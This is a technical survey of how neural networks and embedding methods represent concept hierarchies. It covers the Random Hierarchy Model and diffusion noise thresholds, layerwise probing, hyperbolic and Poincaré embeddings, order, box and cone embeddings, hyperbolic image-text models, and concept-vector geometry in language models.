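The levels in the model are levels of composition, with invariance to the choice among synonyms. No class is a subcategory of another, so a network can master the task without representing anything like "mammal". The definition requires each rule to replace a feature with more than one other feature (s > 1). If s were 1, "mammal" could expand to just "dog" or "cat", which would be an is-a link. A network trained to output "mammal" on such data might well detect dogs in one layer and mammals in the next, but this depends on the general category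 being the required answer, and most image classifiers have to output the specific one.

### Adding noise to an image and removing it

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, looked for signs of the same structure in photographs. They added a chosen amount of noise to a photograph, used a diffusion model, which is trained to generate images by removing noise, to remove it, and compared the result with the original. A little noise changed only details, such as a leopard's eyes. At a certain threshold, the class of the object suddenly changed, but some details of the original survived. A dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the headlights. Earlier work had suggested that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features.

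Sclocchi and colleagues ran 10,000 original images and their regenerated versions through an image classifier and compared the vectors at each layer. Similarity in the early layers declined smoothly as the noise increased. Similarity between the final class scores dropped sharply about halfway along the noise scale, and beyond that point the early-layer vectors were the most similar.

The Random Hierarchy Model reproduces this pattern, and a simplified calculation shows why there is a threshold. Suppose that noise leaves a probability p of identifying each low-level feature correctly, so that a whole group of s features is correct with probability $q = p^s$. The probability p′ for the feature one level up is then approximately

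$$p' = \frac{q + c f (1-q)}{q + f (1-q)}, \qquad c = \frac{m-1}{mv-1}, \qquad f = \frac{m}{v^{s-1}}$$

where f is the fraction of all possible groups that the rules allow, and c is the fraction of the other allowed groups that are synonyms of the correct one. With s = 2, m = 8 and v = 32, f is 0.25. Starting from p = 0.5, the probability rises to 0.58 one level up and 0.68 two levels up, because most misreadings produce groups that the rules forbid and the neighbouring features correct them. Starting from p = 0.2, it falls to 0.17 and then 0.13. The dividing line is p ≈ 0.29. In a tall hierarchy, the class is therefore almost certain on one side of the line and close to a random guess on the other, while the low-level features degrade gradually. If s × f is greater than 1, errors spread upwards faster than the neighbours can correct them, and any noise is enough to lose the class.

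In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) further predicted that low-level features should change together in large blocks near the threshold, because a change in one high-level feature alters everything below it. They found the expected peak in block size for photographs and for Wikipedia text. For photographs, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) places the peak at 0.6 to 0.7 of the full noising time.

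A sudden change of class also occurs in data that consist of separate clusters with no levels, so the argument for a hierarchy depends on the survival of low-level details and on the correlated blocks. The comparison of photographs assumes that a classifier's layers correspond to the levels of an image, so it cannot be independent evidence for that correspondence. These levels run from edges through parts to objects. Testing for is-a levels would require another comparison, such as whether it takes less noise to turn a leopard into a different cat than into a piece of furniture.

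Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, came closer to this question by probing a model that fills in masked words over 32 steps, which are stages of generation rather than layers. At the first step, probes identified a word's broad semantic category with 60% accuracy and the exact word with 13%. At the last step, the figures were 62% and 16%. The category was easier to identify throughout, but both scores barely changed, so there is little sign that the model settles the category before the word. The exact-word probe was also at a disadvantage, because a third of the test words had not appeared in its training data.

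### Whether "animal" sits deeper than "dog"

Successive layers of a network could move either up or down an is-a hierarchy. A network might detect dogs and cats first and merge them into "mammal" later, or it might separate animals from artifacts first and distinguish dog breeds later.

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, found that general categories appeared in earlier layers than specific ones. They ran 90,000 photographs from 300 classes through ResNet152, a convolutional network with 152 layers, and, without using the class labels, looked for density peaks, which are regions of the latent space where many images lie close together. The input had two large peaks, roughly light images and dark ones, which the network had removed by layer 34. By layer 97 two new peaks had appeared, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artifacts,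 and at layer 142 they still contained 97% of the images. Within about ten layers they broke up, with peaks for groups such as insects, birds and ships at layer 148 and approximately one peak for each class near the output.

The early separation of animals from artifacts was imprecise. On a scale from 0 (no correspondence) to 1 (a perfect match), the peaks at layer 142 matched this division with a score of 0.22, while the later peaks matched the individual classes with 0.55.

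In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) tested directly whether a similar network, ResNet-50, encodes general categories in its earlier layers. Linear probes identified both individual classes and broad groups most accurately from the highest layers. No intermediate layer came close to the top layer's accuracy, even for broad groups. This is compatible with the density peaks, because a rough division between animals and artifacts can appear early and continue to sharpen until the end. Neither result supports the idea that the network represents "animal" in deeper layers than "dog".

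Results from a different kind of network suggest the opposite. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate sparse autoencoder to each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. For each feature, they found the smallest WordNet category that contained all the image classes it responded to, and calculated the share of that category's classes it covered. At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. One responded to seven kinds of bird, only 12% of the bird classes in the dataset. Ninety features at layer 36 each covered a whole category of two or more classes, such as woodwind instruments or warships.

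General features therefore became more common with depth, after many single-class features had already appeared. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also reports that coverage was substantially higher for these features than for random projections, which served as a control. But 90 is less than 1% of the 12,288 features at that layer, and some of the categories are tiny, such as whales, which has only two classes. The autoencoders also received only the vector that DINOv2 uses to summarise the image, which holds almost no information in the early layers. The vectors for individual patches could have represented general categories in earlier layers.

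Different levels of generality can share the same layers. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes groups of features in the language model Gemma 2 2B that are involved in classifying 26 animals. The features for an animal's biological class were usually a subset of those for its order, which were usually a subset of those for its family, so more specific categories tended to use the same features plus some extra ones. However, the model did not perform the task reliably, and the researchers left the result out of their main findings.

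A network built to have the general-to-specific order suggests what clear evidence of it would look like. *HCL-FF* (2026) describes an image classifier in which each layer has its own training objective. Early layers are trained on broad categories and later layers on finer ones. The first few layers were good at broad categories and poor at specific classes, and performance on specific classes improved with depth. In two comparison networks, where every layer was trained to distinguish all the classes, the early layers were better at specific classes and worse at broad categories.

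To show the same order in an ordinary network, researchers would need a fair comparison between levels, since guessing one of three groups is easier than guessing one of 1,000 classes. Malashin and colleagues provide a suitable baseline: random groups of classes with the same sizes as the real ones. By the end of training, ResNet-50 put 97.7% of images in the right real group, but it also scored 87.6% on the random groups, mostly because identifying the class is enough to get the group right. The layer at which accuracy on real groups first exceeds accuracy on random ones would be more informative than the final accuracy. That layer would have to change consistently from animal to mammal to dog to poodle, as well as along other branches of the hierarchy and in several networks.

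Photographs of machines in meadows and animals in kitchens would help rule out simpler cues, since an early layer could partly separate animals from artifacts by detecting grass. If the network works from general to specific, erasing the difference between animals and artifacts in a middle layer should impair its later recognition of individual classes. Olson and colleagues list causal interventions among the next steps for their own method.

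## Hierarchy as distance and containment, in flat and curved spaces

Even if "animal" and "dog" can share a layer, their positions within it may express the hierarchy. In one of the two main approaches, the distance between two points reflects the number of is-a links between the concepts. In the other, a general concept is a region that contains its children. Distance is symmetric, so only containment can show which concept is the parent.

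### Fitting a tree into flat space

Suppose that in a small tree of concepts, mammal is a child of animal, and dog and cat are children of mammal. The tree distance between two concepts is the number of links on the path between them. Flat (Euclidean) space cannot match these distances exactly, however many dimensions it has. Dog is one link from mammal, mammal is one link from animal, and dog is two links from animal, so mammal would have to lie exactly halfway between dog and animal. For the same reason, it would have to lie halfway between cat and animal. Dog and cat would then be at the same point, even though they are two links apart in the tree.

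The difficulty disappears if squared distances have to match instead, as Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) proved in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. Give every link its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others, and place each concept at the sum of the vectors on the links above it:

$$\text{animal} = 0,\quad \text{mammal} = e_1,\quad \text{bird} = e_2,\quad \text{dog} = e_1 + e_3,\quad \text{cat} = e_1 + e_4$$

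Subtracting bird from dog gives $e_1 + e_3 - e_2$. By Pythagoras its squared length is 3, which is the number of links on the path from dog to bird. Subtracting cat from dog gives $e_3 - e_4$, with squared length 2, because the shared link to mammal cancels. In every tree, the squared distance between two concepts equals the number of links on the path between them, since each of those links contributes 1 and all other links cancel or never appear. A tree with n concepts needs n − 1 dimensions. Coenen and colleagues showed that squaring is the lowest power that works for every tree.

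In this arrangement, the squared length of a concept's vector equals its depth in the tree (1 for mammal, 2 for dog). Length therefore distinguishes a parent from its child, which the distance between them cannot do. Each child's vector is its parent's vector plus a step at right angles to it. Park, Choe and colleagues also derive this structure for concept directions in language models.

The theorem covers trees, but some hierarchies in which a concept has more than one parent also fit. If spoon is a child of both cutlery and container, and both of these are children of artifact, the four concepts fit at the corners of a square. A third parent of the same kind makes an exact fit impossible. All three parents would have to lie at distance 1 from both artifact and spoon, which places them on a sphere around the midpoint between those two. Each pair of parents would also have to be a full diameter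 of that sphere apart, which is impossible for three points.

The exact construction would need about 82,000 dimensions for WordNet's nouns, far more than language models have, but an approximate version needs fewer. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so Coenen and colleagues suggest giving each link a random unit vector. They make the argument for spaces with many more dimensions than the tree has nodes, but the typical error depends on the length of the path rather than the size of the tree. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance between two concepts 20 links apart averages 20, with a typical error of about 0.4. A flat space with a few thousand dimensions can therefore hold a good approximation of WordNet's whole noun tree.

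### Finding tree distances in language models

Coenen and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier discovery about grammar. A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away despite standing right next to it. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether distances between a model's word vectors follow such trees. Because those vectors also carry much other information, their structural probe first applies a linear map B, chosen to minimise

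$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left|\, d(w_i, w_j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \,\right|$$

where s is a sentence with |s| words, d is the tree distance between two words and $h_i$ is the embedding of word i. Choosing B amounts to choosing an inner product, which a language model's training objective leaves open. A second probe uses the squared length of $Bh_i$ to predict a word's depth in the tree.

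Hewitt and Manning recovered a tree from the predicted distances by joining the words of each sentence with the set of links that had the smallest total length. For BERT-large, these links included 82.5% of the true ones. Their best baseline, which passed word vectors through a network with random weights, reached 59.8%. A fair test also has to control for word order, since neighbouring words are often linked. One baseline in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore predicts each tree distance from the gap between the two words' positions, plus a little noise.

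This is good evidence that the information is present and weaker evidence that the model stores it as distance. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compares the structural probe with a simple parser that has the same number of parameters and reads the same vectors. The parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the links in English, although the probe's distances correlated better with the true distances. Coenen and colleagues also found that the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation, whereas every link would have a squared length of 1 in an exact copy of the tree.

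In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to is-a links. They assembled 35,352 WordNet noun entries, avoiding words with several major meanings, and trained a probe with 200 output dimensions to predict the number of links between any two. They scored it on new nouns by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The best layer scored 0.41 in Llama 2 13B and 0.29 in the smaller Pythia 1.4B. For parse trees, the scores were 0.82 and 0.81.

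A correlation of 0.41 over the whole graph leaves much of the hierarchy unexplained, and a good part of that correlation may come from getting the broad categories right. When Orhan and colleagues restricted the probe to two dimensions, it placed the largest categories well but not the smaller ones or the individual links. Shared words may also raise the correlation. Speech models reached at most 0.1, and models trained on music or environmental sounds scored in the same range as those trained on English speech, apparently because "dog" and "hunting dog" sound alike. Text models can use the same overlap. On the other hand, the number of WordNet links between two nouns is a questionable target, since there is little reason for a model to represent the distance from "dog" to "river" as precisely as that from "dog" to "cat". A probe trained only to separate linked from unlinked nouns recovered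 the graph's connections better than the distance probe did.

Word statistics could also produce the result. Nava and Wyart (2026) report in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that nouns close together in WordNet appear together more often. One way to exclude this explanation is to test models on invented relations. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, gave models short descriptions of made-up family trees, metro maps and room layouts, then probed the names of the people or things at the end of the prompt. In the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, distances correlated with the described structure at about 0.80, compared with nearly zero for the same network with random weights. Shifting vectors within the probed subspace also changed the model's answers.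 Language models can therefore build distance structure for relations they have never encountered. However, the scores fell as the number of entities grew, and none of the tested relations was an is-a relation.

Their probe goes beyond distance by assigning each type of relation a direction, so "left of" always points the same way. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduced this for grammar because squared distance alone does not record the type or direction of a link. The code can't be exact for family trees, because adding vectors gives the same result in any order, so a person's mother's father and father's mother would land on the same point. Similarly, if "is-a" had a single direction, dog and cat would both equal mammal plus the same vector, and the model could not distinguish them.

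### Why curved space has more room

The squared-distance construction uses a new dimension for each link. Suppose we have only two dimensions and want to give each leaf of a tree its own space. If every concept has two children, the number of leaves doubles at each level, but the circumference of a flat circle grows in proportion to its radius, so the leaves run out of room. Hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature, has enough room. With curvature −1, the circumference of a circle of radius r is 2π sinh r, which grows exponentially. If each level lies one unit further out, the space per leaf is as follows.

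| Levels | Leaves | Flat space per leaf | Hyperbolic space per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.98 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.061 | 67.6 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00012 | 1,454 |

Adding dimensions to a flat space helps, since the surface area of a sphere of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions grows as $r^{d-1}$, but for any fixed $d$ a deep enough tree still outgrows that area.

The Poincaré ball is a way to write hyperbolic space in ordinary coordinates. All points lie inside a ball of radius 1, and the distance between u and v is

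$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

The denominator approaches zero near the edge, so distances there grow without limit. A point with coordinate length 0.9 is 2.94 from the centre, and one at 0.99 is 5.29 away.

This geometry resembles a tree because the shortest route between two outlying points bends towards the centre, much as the path between two branches of a tree passes through their common ancestor. Two points at radius 0.9, in directions at right angles to each other, are 5.20 apart, compared with 5.89 for a detour through the centre. At radius 0.99, the distances are 9.89 and 10.59. The detour adds about 0.7 in both cases, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the points move outwards. In flat space, the direct route would be 29% shorter than the detour at any radius.

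Distance from the centre can then represent how specific a concept is. A general concept has to be close to many descendants that are far from one another, so the centre is the best place for it. Its descendants spread out towards the edge, where there is room to keep them apart. However, the geometry does not guarantee that a trained model will arrange its concepts this way.

### Reconstructing WordNet

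Nickel and Kiela tested the idea on WordNet in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (2017). They took 743,241 pairs of a noun and one of its direct or indirect ancestors, and adjusted the nouns' positions until related nouns were closer than randomly chosen unrelated ones. They then scored the embeddings by how highly each related noun ranked by distance. Perfect scores are a mean rank of 1 and a mean average precision (MAP) of 1. For mammals alone, five dimensions gave a mean rank of 1.26 and a MAP of 0.927. For all nouns, ten dimensions gave a mean rank of 4.02. Flat embeddings did far worse, with a mean rank of about 1,281 and a MAP of 0.14 in 50 dimensions.

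The gap was large because the flat embeddings had been poorly trained. When Bansal and Benton repeated the experiment in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph* (2021), flat embeddings with 50 dimensions reached a mean rank of 1.8 and a MAP of 0.889, better than hyperbolic embeddings with 200 dimensions. The hyperbolic scores hardly changed from the original study. Hyperbolic embeddings still do better at very low dimensions, and *Modality Matching Matters* (2025) reports the same pattern when embeddings have to recover ancestors in data on relationships between languages.

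The task is also less demanding than it looks. The training pairs include indirect ancestors, so the embedding is given many relations that it would otherwise have to infer from the direct links. *A Geometry-Aware Algorithm to Learn Hierarchical Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* (2024) reports that Nickel and Kiela's method does much worse on the same nouns when it is given only the direct links. Reconstruction also tests only how well the embedding stores relations it has already seen. When *Intrinsic Associative Memory on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) withheld 1,000 relations from a ten-dimensional hyperbolic embedding of WordNet, their mean rank was 477. This is far better than chance among some 82,000 nouns, but much worse than the single-digit ranks for known pairs.

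Hyperbolic embeddings can also use fewer dimensions if their coordinates are more precise. In *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2018), Sala, De Sa and colleagues placed WordNet's nouns in just two dimensions by a direct construction, without training, and reached a MAP of 0.989. But each coordinate needed almost 500 bits. With 32 bits, they needed ten dimensions. Points far from the centre need this precision because they crowd against the edge of the ball. A point at hyperbolic distance r from the centre lies about $1 - 2e^{-r}$ from it in ordinary Euclidean distance, and standard 64-bit numbers cannot distinguish this from 1 once r exceeds about 37. Longer paths in the tree need proportionally more bits. A few coordinates with hundreds of bits each can hold as much information as many coarse ones, so a representation with few dimensions is not necessarily compact.

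### Concepts as regions

Order embeddings, which Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues introduced in 2015, give each concept a vector of non-negative numbers. A child must be at least as large as its parent in every coordinate. If mammal is (1, 0), dog is (2, 1) and cat is (1, 2), both animals fall under mammal and neither falls under the other. The most general concept sits at the origin. In training, a true pair incurs the penalty

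$$E = \lVert \max(0,\ \text{parent} - \text{child})\rVert^2$$

which is zero once the order holds. The squared-distance tree already satisfies this condition, since dog ($e_1 + e_3$) is at least as large as mammal ($e_1$) in every coordinate. One set of points in flat space can therefore express both tree distance and is-a direction.

Order embeddings cannot represent categories as mutually exclusive, though, because any two regions overlap. The region for dog contains every point with coordinates of at least (2, 1), and the region for cat contains every point with coordinates of at least (1, 2). Both contain (2, 2), although no animal is both a dog and a cat.

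Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018) used cones in hyperbolic space instead. Each concept is the tip of a cone that opens away from the centre, with a half-angle of

$$\psi(x) = \arcsin\left(K\,\frac{1 - \lVert x\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

where K is a constant. With K = 0.1, the half-angle is about 29° for a point at 0.2, 9° at 0.5 and 1° at 0.9, so specific concepts have narrower cones. The formula guarantees that the cone of any point inside a larger cone lies entirely within it, which makes the relation transitive. The cones of dog and cat can also be disjoint. On predicting withheld is-a links in WordNet, *Hyperbolic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) lists scores of 92.8% and 94.4% for the method, which Ganea and colleagues obtained in five and ten dimensions with half of the indirect links available in training.

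Box embeddings, from work by Vilnis, Li and colleagues in 2018, represent each concept as a box in flat space, with sides parallel to the axes. The volumes of the boxes behave like probabilities. Suppose mammal is a square with side 4 and dog is a 2 × 1 rectangle inside it. All of dog lies in mammal, so the probability of mammal given dog is 1, while the probability of dog given mammal is 2/16. If a third box, for pets, covers half of the dog box, the probability of pet given dog is 1/2. Boxes can nest, overlap or stay apart, so they handle multiple parents and partial membership more naturally than trees do. They are harder to train, because when two boxes don't touch, a small move leaves their overlap at zero. Later versions soften the edges to avoid this.

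All of these methods build containment in, whereas *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) looks for it in ordinary language-model embeddings. The method finds directions for attributes and measures how strongly each concept projects onto them. One concept counts as falling under another if it projects strongly enough onto the other's attributes, much as in an order embedding. Checked against WordNet, the method reached F1 scores (which penalise both missed and false links) of up to 77.1 out of 100 for animals and 75.6 for foods, well above random directions and a method based on category averages. The embeddings therefore carry some information about which concept falls under which, but many links were still wrong or missing, and the attribute directions were fitted separately using labelled examples.

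### Hierarchy as causal order in spacetime

Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Meaning*, took their regions from special relativity. Each concept is an event with two spatial coordinates and a time. A parent can reach its child if the child's time is later than the parent's by more than the spatial distance between them, with the speed of light set to 1. The points a parent can reach form its future light cone, which should contain all of its descendants.

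The procedure is simple.

1. Give every concept a random position in space and set all times to zero.
2. For each pair of child and ancestor, check whether the child lies in the ancestor's future light cone. If not, move the child later until it does, by a margin of 0.00001.
3. Repeat until no pair violates the rule.
4. To read off a concept's parent, find the event in its past with the smallest spacetime interval, a quantity equal to the squared time difference minus the squared spatial distance.

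In batches of 10,000 nouns, this recovered the full chain of ancestors for about 90% of the nouns. Anabalón and colleagues then compared the remainder with WordNet and moved each misplaced child almost onto the edge of its true parent's light cone, until every chain was correct. They report a perfect result for all 82,115 nouns after reducing each to one chain of ancestors. They report the same for 1,182 mammals, ten of which have two chains because one concept in that part of WordNet has two parents. The second parent counts if its interval is within 0.000001 of the first parent's.

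This method stores a known hierarchy efficiently, using three coordinates per noun. It does not test whether a hierarchy can be inferred from geometry, because the repair step uses the known hierarchy and no links are withheld. Because the margins are tiny, the information is stored in the later decimal places of the coordinates, as it is in low-dimensional hyperbolic embeddings.

Anabalón and colleagues go further and suggest that all discrete data may have a perfect three-dimensional representation. This is false in general if causal order has to match the is-a order exactly. Felsner, Fishburn and Trotter proved in 1999 that some finite orderings cannot be represented by nested balls in any number of dimensions, and nesting of balls is mathematically the same as causal order in flat spacetime. This limit does not apply to trees, but it can apply to hierarchies with many shared parents.

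### Hyperbolic models of images and text

Image-text models such as CLIP learn to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. A caption is usually more general than its image, since "a dog" fits many photographs. To capture this difference, several groups have trained such models in hyperbolic space. MERU (2023) combined hyperbolic distance with a penalty for images that fall outside their caption's entailment cone. HyCoCLIP (2025) added image regions and the phrases that describe them, and PHyCLIP (2026) used several hyperbolic spaces side by side. All three are meant to place general concepts near the origin and specific ones further out.

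Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, examined seven released versions of these models and trained others themselves. They first asked how curved the space is where the embeddings lie. Curvature alone doesn't settle this, because a small enough patch of any curved surface is almost flat. The relevant quantity is

$$u = \sqrt{c}\,\rho$$

where c is the strength of the curvature and ρ is the length of the embedding. Distances near the origin stretch by a factor of u/arsinh(u), which reaches a 10% distortion at u ≈ 0.84. The largest value for any image embedding was 0.37, a distortion of 2.2%. For two of the models, Kim and colleagues also compared hyperbolic distances between pairs of embeddings with flat ones, and the typical ratio was 0.998 or 0.999.

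Training had pushed the curvature of the released models down to the minimum allowed. When Kim and colleagues lowered that limit from 0.1 to 0.001 in HyCoCLIP, the curvature fell to about 0.009 and the embeddings grew to compensate, leaving u near 0.2. Accuracy at matching images and captions rose slightly, by 1 to 2 percentage points on one benchmark. Chou and Alam had already observed in 2024 that curvature falls to its minimum in such models, and that flat versions of CLIP can match or beat them.

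The entailment cones explain part of this. In these models the half-angle of a cone is

$$\omega = \arcsin\left(\frac{2K}{\sqrt{c}\,\rho}\right)$$

With K = 0.1, the half-angle of a caption's cone is about 14° at u = 0.84 but reaches its maximum of 90° at u = 0.2, where the cone covers half the space. Training can therefore satisfy the penalty by lowering the curvature until the cones are wide enough, without learning which concepts are more general. Most cones in the trained models were at or close to the 90° maximum. In the runs where Kim and colleagues tracked the effect, the entailment penalty contributed most to lowering the curvature, but the curvature kept falling, more slowly, after they removed the penalty.

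General concepts might still lie nearer to the origin, since that is possible in flat space too. Kim and colleagues tested this by comparing the 100 classes of the image collection CIFAR-100 with their 20 broader categories and counting how often the specific class had the longer embedding. The rates ranged from 35% to 61%, and no released model did better than random pairings of classes and categories. However, the test could reliably detect only an excess of about 13.5 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a smaller effect. A different test, which compared lengths within each branch, found a small difference between general and specific concepts in one MERU model. In regressions that predicted WordNet-style tree distance from the angle between embeddings, adding their lengths brought no detectable improvement, so the models' hierarchical structure appears to lie mostly in directions.

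A different training penalty may preserve the intended geometry. In 2026, Huynh and colleagues published ARGENT, a method that removes the link between a caption's length and the width of its cone, and reported gains over HyCoCLIP. It is still an open question whether ARGENT's embeddings reach a region where curvature matters.

### Hyperbolic language models and tree-like embeddings

Similar reasoning has led researchers to build hyperbolic language models. In *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2024) retrained existing text encoders in a Poincaré ball with two penalties, one that groups related concepts and one that pulls parents towards the centre. The retrained encoders predicted is-a links better than the originals, as expected after direct training on a hierarchy. In 2025 Neil He and colleagues trained a family of hyperbolic language models called HELM from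 scratch, with up to about a billion parameters. They reported gains of up to 4% over comparable flat designs on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Researchers would have to measure u and the order of parents and children, as Kim and colleagues did, to find out whether the models used their curvature, because test scores cannot show this.

The motivation often comes from measurements suggesting that ordinary embeddings are already tree-like. The usual measure splits four points into two pairs and adds the distances within each pair, such as dog–cat plus robin–eagle. There are three ways to pair the points, and in an exact tree the two largest of the three sums are always equal. δ is half the largest difference between those two sums across all groups of four points. Researchers usually divide 2δ by the largest distance in the data, which gives a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means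 an exact tree. In *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (2020), Khrulkov and colleagues found values around 0.2 for the embeddings of several image classifiers. Menglin Yang and colleagues (2024) also reported that the token vectors of large language models are highly tree-like.

A low δ is weak evidence of an is-a hierarchy. If all points are equally far apart, the three sums are identical and δ is exactly 0, but the corresponding tree is a star, with every item attached to a single hub and no levels in between. Random points in high-dimensional space are nearly equidistant, so they look tree-like too. In 4,096 dimensions, the distances between points drawn from a normal distribution typically vary by only about 1%. A low δ is therefore meaningful only if it is lower than that of a random cloud with the same dimension and spread. Even then, it doesn't show which tree fits the points or where its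 root is, and the tree could group words by topic or spelling.

Vector length is also confounded with word frequency. Yang and colleagues found that frequent tokens tend to lie closer to the origin than rare ones. Very general words are often frequent, so this can look like an ordering by generality. But "dog" is much more common than "mammal", so an ordering by frequency would put "dog" closer to the origin than its parent category.

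PAIR, a Google research group, called the squared-distance construction a possible "low-tech alternative" to hyperbolic geometry, provided that the space has enough dimensions. The case for this view is strong for networks whose embeddings have thousands of dimensions. Random directions are enough to embed a tree approximately. With 50 or more dimensions, well-trained flat embeddings store WordNet's noun hierarchy at least as well as hyperbolic ones, and the image-text models with built-in curvature ended training in an almost flat region. Curvature has a clearer advantage when an application allows only a few dimensions.

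Capacity is only part of the dispute, because built-in curvature might still help a network learn a hierarchy from fewer examples or extend it to new concepts. A convincing test would train flat and hyperbolic models with the same data, size and tuning effort, confirm that the hyperbolic model operates at a large u, and compare the two on concepts whose parents neither model has seen.

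## Hierarchy as vector addition: a general concept plus refinements

A network could also represent a hierarchy by adding vectors. The vector for "mammal" would be the vector for "animal" plus a refinement that separates mammals from other animals, and "dog" would add a further refinement. Park and colleagues derived this structure from a definition of what a concept vector should do, then looked for it in the unembedding vectors of two language models. Critics objected that the same measurements give similar results for nonsense categories.

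### What a concept vector should do

The theory covers the last step of a language model, where the model compares its state ℓ with the vector g(y) of every token y. Both ℓ and g(y) are in the transformed coordinates described below. For each attribute w, such as being an animal, Y(w) is the set of tokens that have it. An attribute z is subordinate to w if Y(z) ⊆ Y(w), which is the set-inclusion definition of is-a applied to tokens.

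Let W be the question of whether the next token has the attribute, with W = 1 for yes. A vector $\bar\ell_W$ represents the attribute if, for every state ℓ and every α > 0,

$$P(W=1 \mid \ell + \alpha\bar\ell_W) > P(W=1 \mid \ell) \quad\text{and}\quad P(Z \mid \ell + \alpha\bar\ell_W) = P(Z \mid \ell)$$

The second condition applies to every concept Z that can vary independently of W and to every distinction within W. Adding the animal vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of an English word against a French one, or of a mammal against a bird. Park and colleagues required independence from separate concepts in their earlier theory of pairs such as male and female, and they added the condition on sub-concepts to deal with hierarchies. Without it, a vector that favoured mammals over birds could count as the vector for "animal", even though it mixes "animal" and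 "mammal".

### Why concept vectors have lengths

A direction has no natural length, so we can't meaningfully add one direction to another. The condition on sub-concepts gives each direction a length. In a 2025 talk, Park and colleagues used the tokens "flower", "car", "tiger" and "dog" to explain why.

1. Tigers and dogs are both animals, so adding the animal vector must leave the odds between the two tokens unchanged. Those odds depend only on the difference between the tokens' scores, so both tokens must have the same dot product with the animal vector.
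2. Flowers and cars are both non-animals, so their tokens must also share a dot product with it.
3. Adding the vector must raise the odds of "tiger" against "car", so the animals' dot product must be the larger one.
4. Shifting all token vectors by the same amount adds the same number to every score, which changes no probabilities. We can therefore choose the origin so that the dot product is zero for all non-animals.

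The gap between animals and non-animals now gives a natural length. If we make the length of the vector equal to the animals' projection onto its direction, we get

$$\bar\ell_w^\top g(y) = \begin{cases} \lVert\bar\ell_w\rVert^2 & \text{if } y \in Y(w) \\ 0 & \text{if } y \notin Y(w) \end{cases}$$

This is Theorem 4 in the paper. Subtraction now makes sense too. The bird vector minus the mammal vector represents the contrast between the two.

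If the rule held exactly, "cat" would be as much an animal as "dog", and "penguin" as much a bird as "robin", so the category's direction would not encode how typical each member is. Park and colleagues expect trained vectors to follow the rule only approximately, with projections that scatter around the two values by a small amount compared with the gap between them.

### Refinements at right angles

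Theorem 8 concerns the relation between a parent and its child. If both have vectors of this kind, then

$$\bar\ell_{\text{parent}} \perp \bar\ell_{\text{child}} - \bar\ell_{\text{parent}}$$

We can see why by subtracting the animal vector from the mammal vector. By the previous rule, the difference has one dot product with all mammals, another with all other animals, and zero with everything else, so it represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. That contrast is a distinction within "animal", so adding the animal vector must not change it. In the coordinates that Park and colleagues use, the difference is therefore perpendicular to the animal vector.

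The other parts of the theorem follow from this one. The animal vector and the difference between the animal and plant vectors are both perpendicular to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors. Successive refinements, such as from animal to mammal and from mammal to dog, are perpendicular to each other.

Five vectors in an invented three-dimensional space satisfy these conditions.

| Concept | Vector | Refinement of its parent | Squared length |
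|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (2, 0, 0) | | 4 |
| mammal | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 8 |
| bird | (2, −2, 0) | (0, −2, 0) | 8 |
| dog | (2, 2, 2√2) | (0, 0, 2√2) | 16 |
| cat | (2, 2, −2√2) | (0, 0, −2√2) | 16 |

The dot product of animal with the mammal refinement is 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 0, and that of mammal with the dog refinement is also 0, so by Pythagoras the squared lengths add, giving 4 + 4 = 8 for mammal and 8 + 8 = 16 for dog. If each word has the same vector as its concept, the rule about dot products also holds. Mammal · dog is 4 + 4 = 8, the squared length of mammal, and bird · dog is 4 − 4 = 0.

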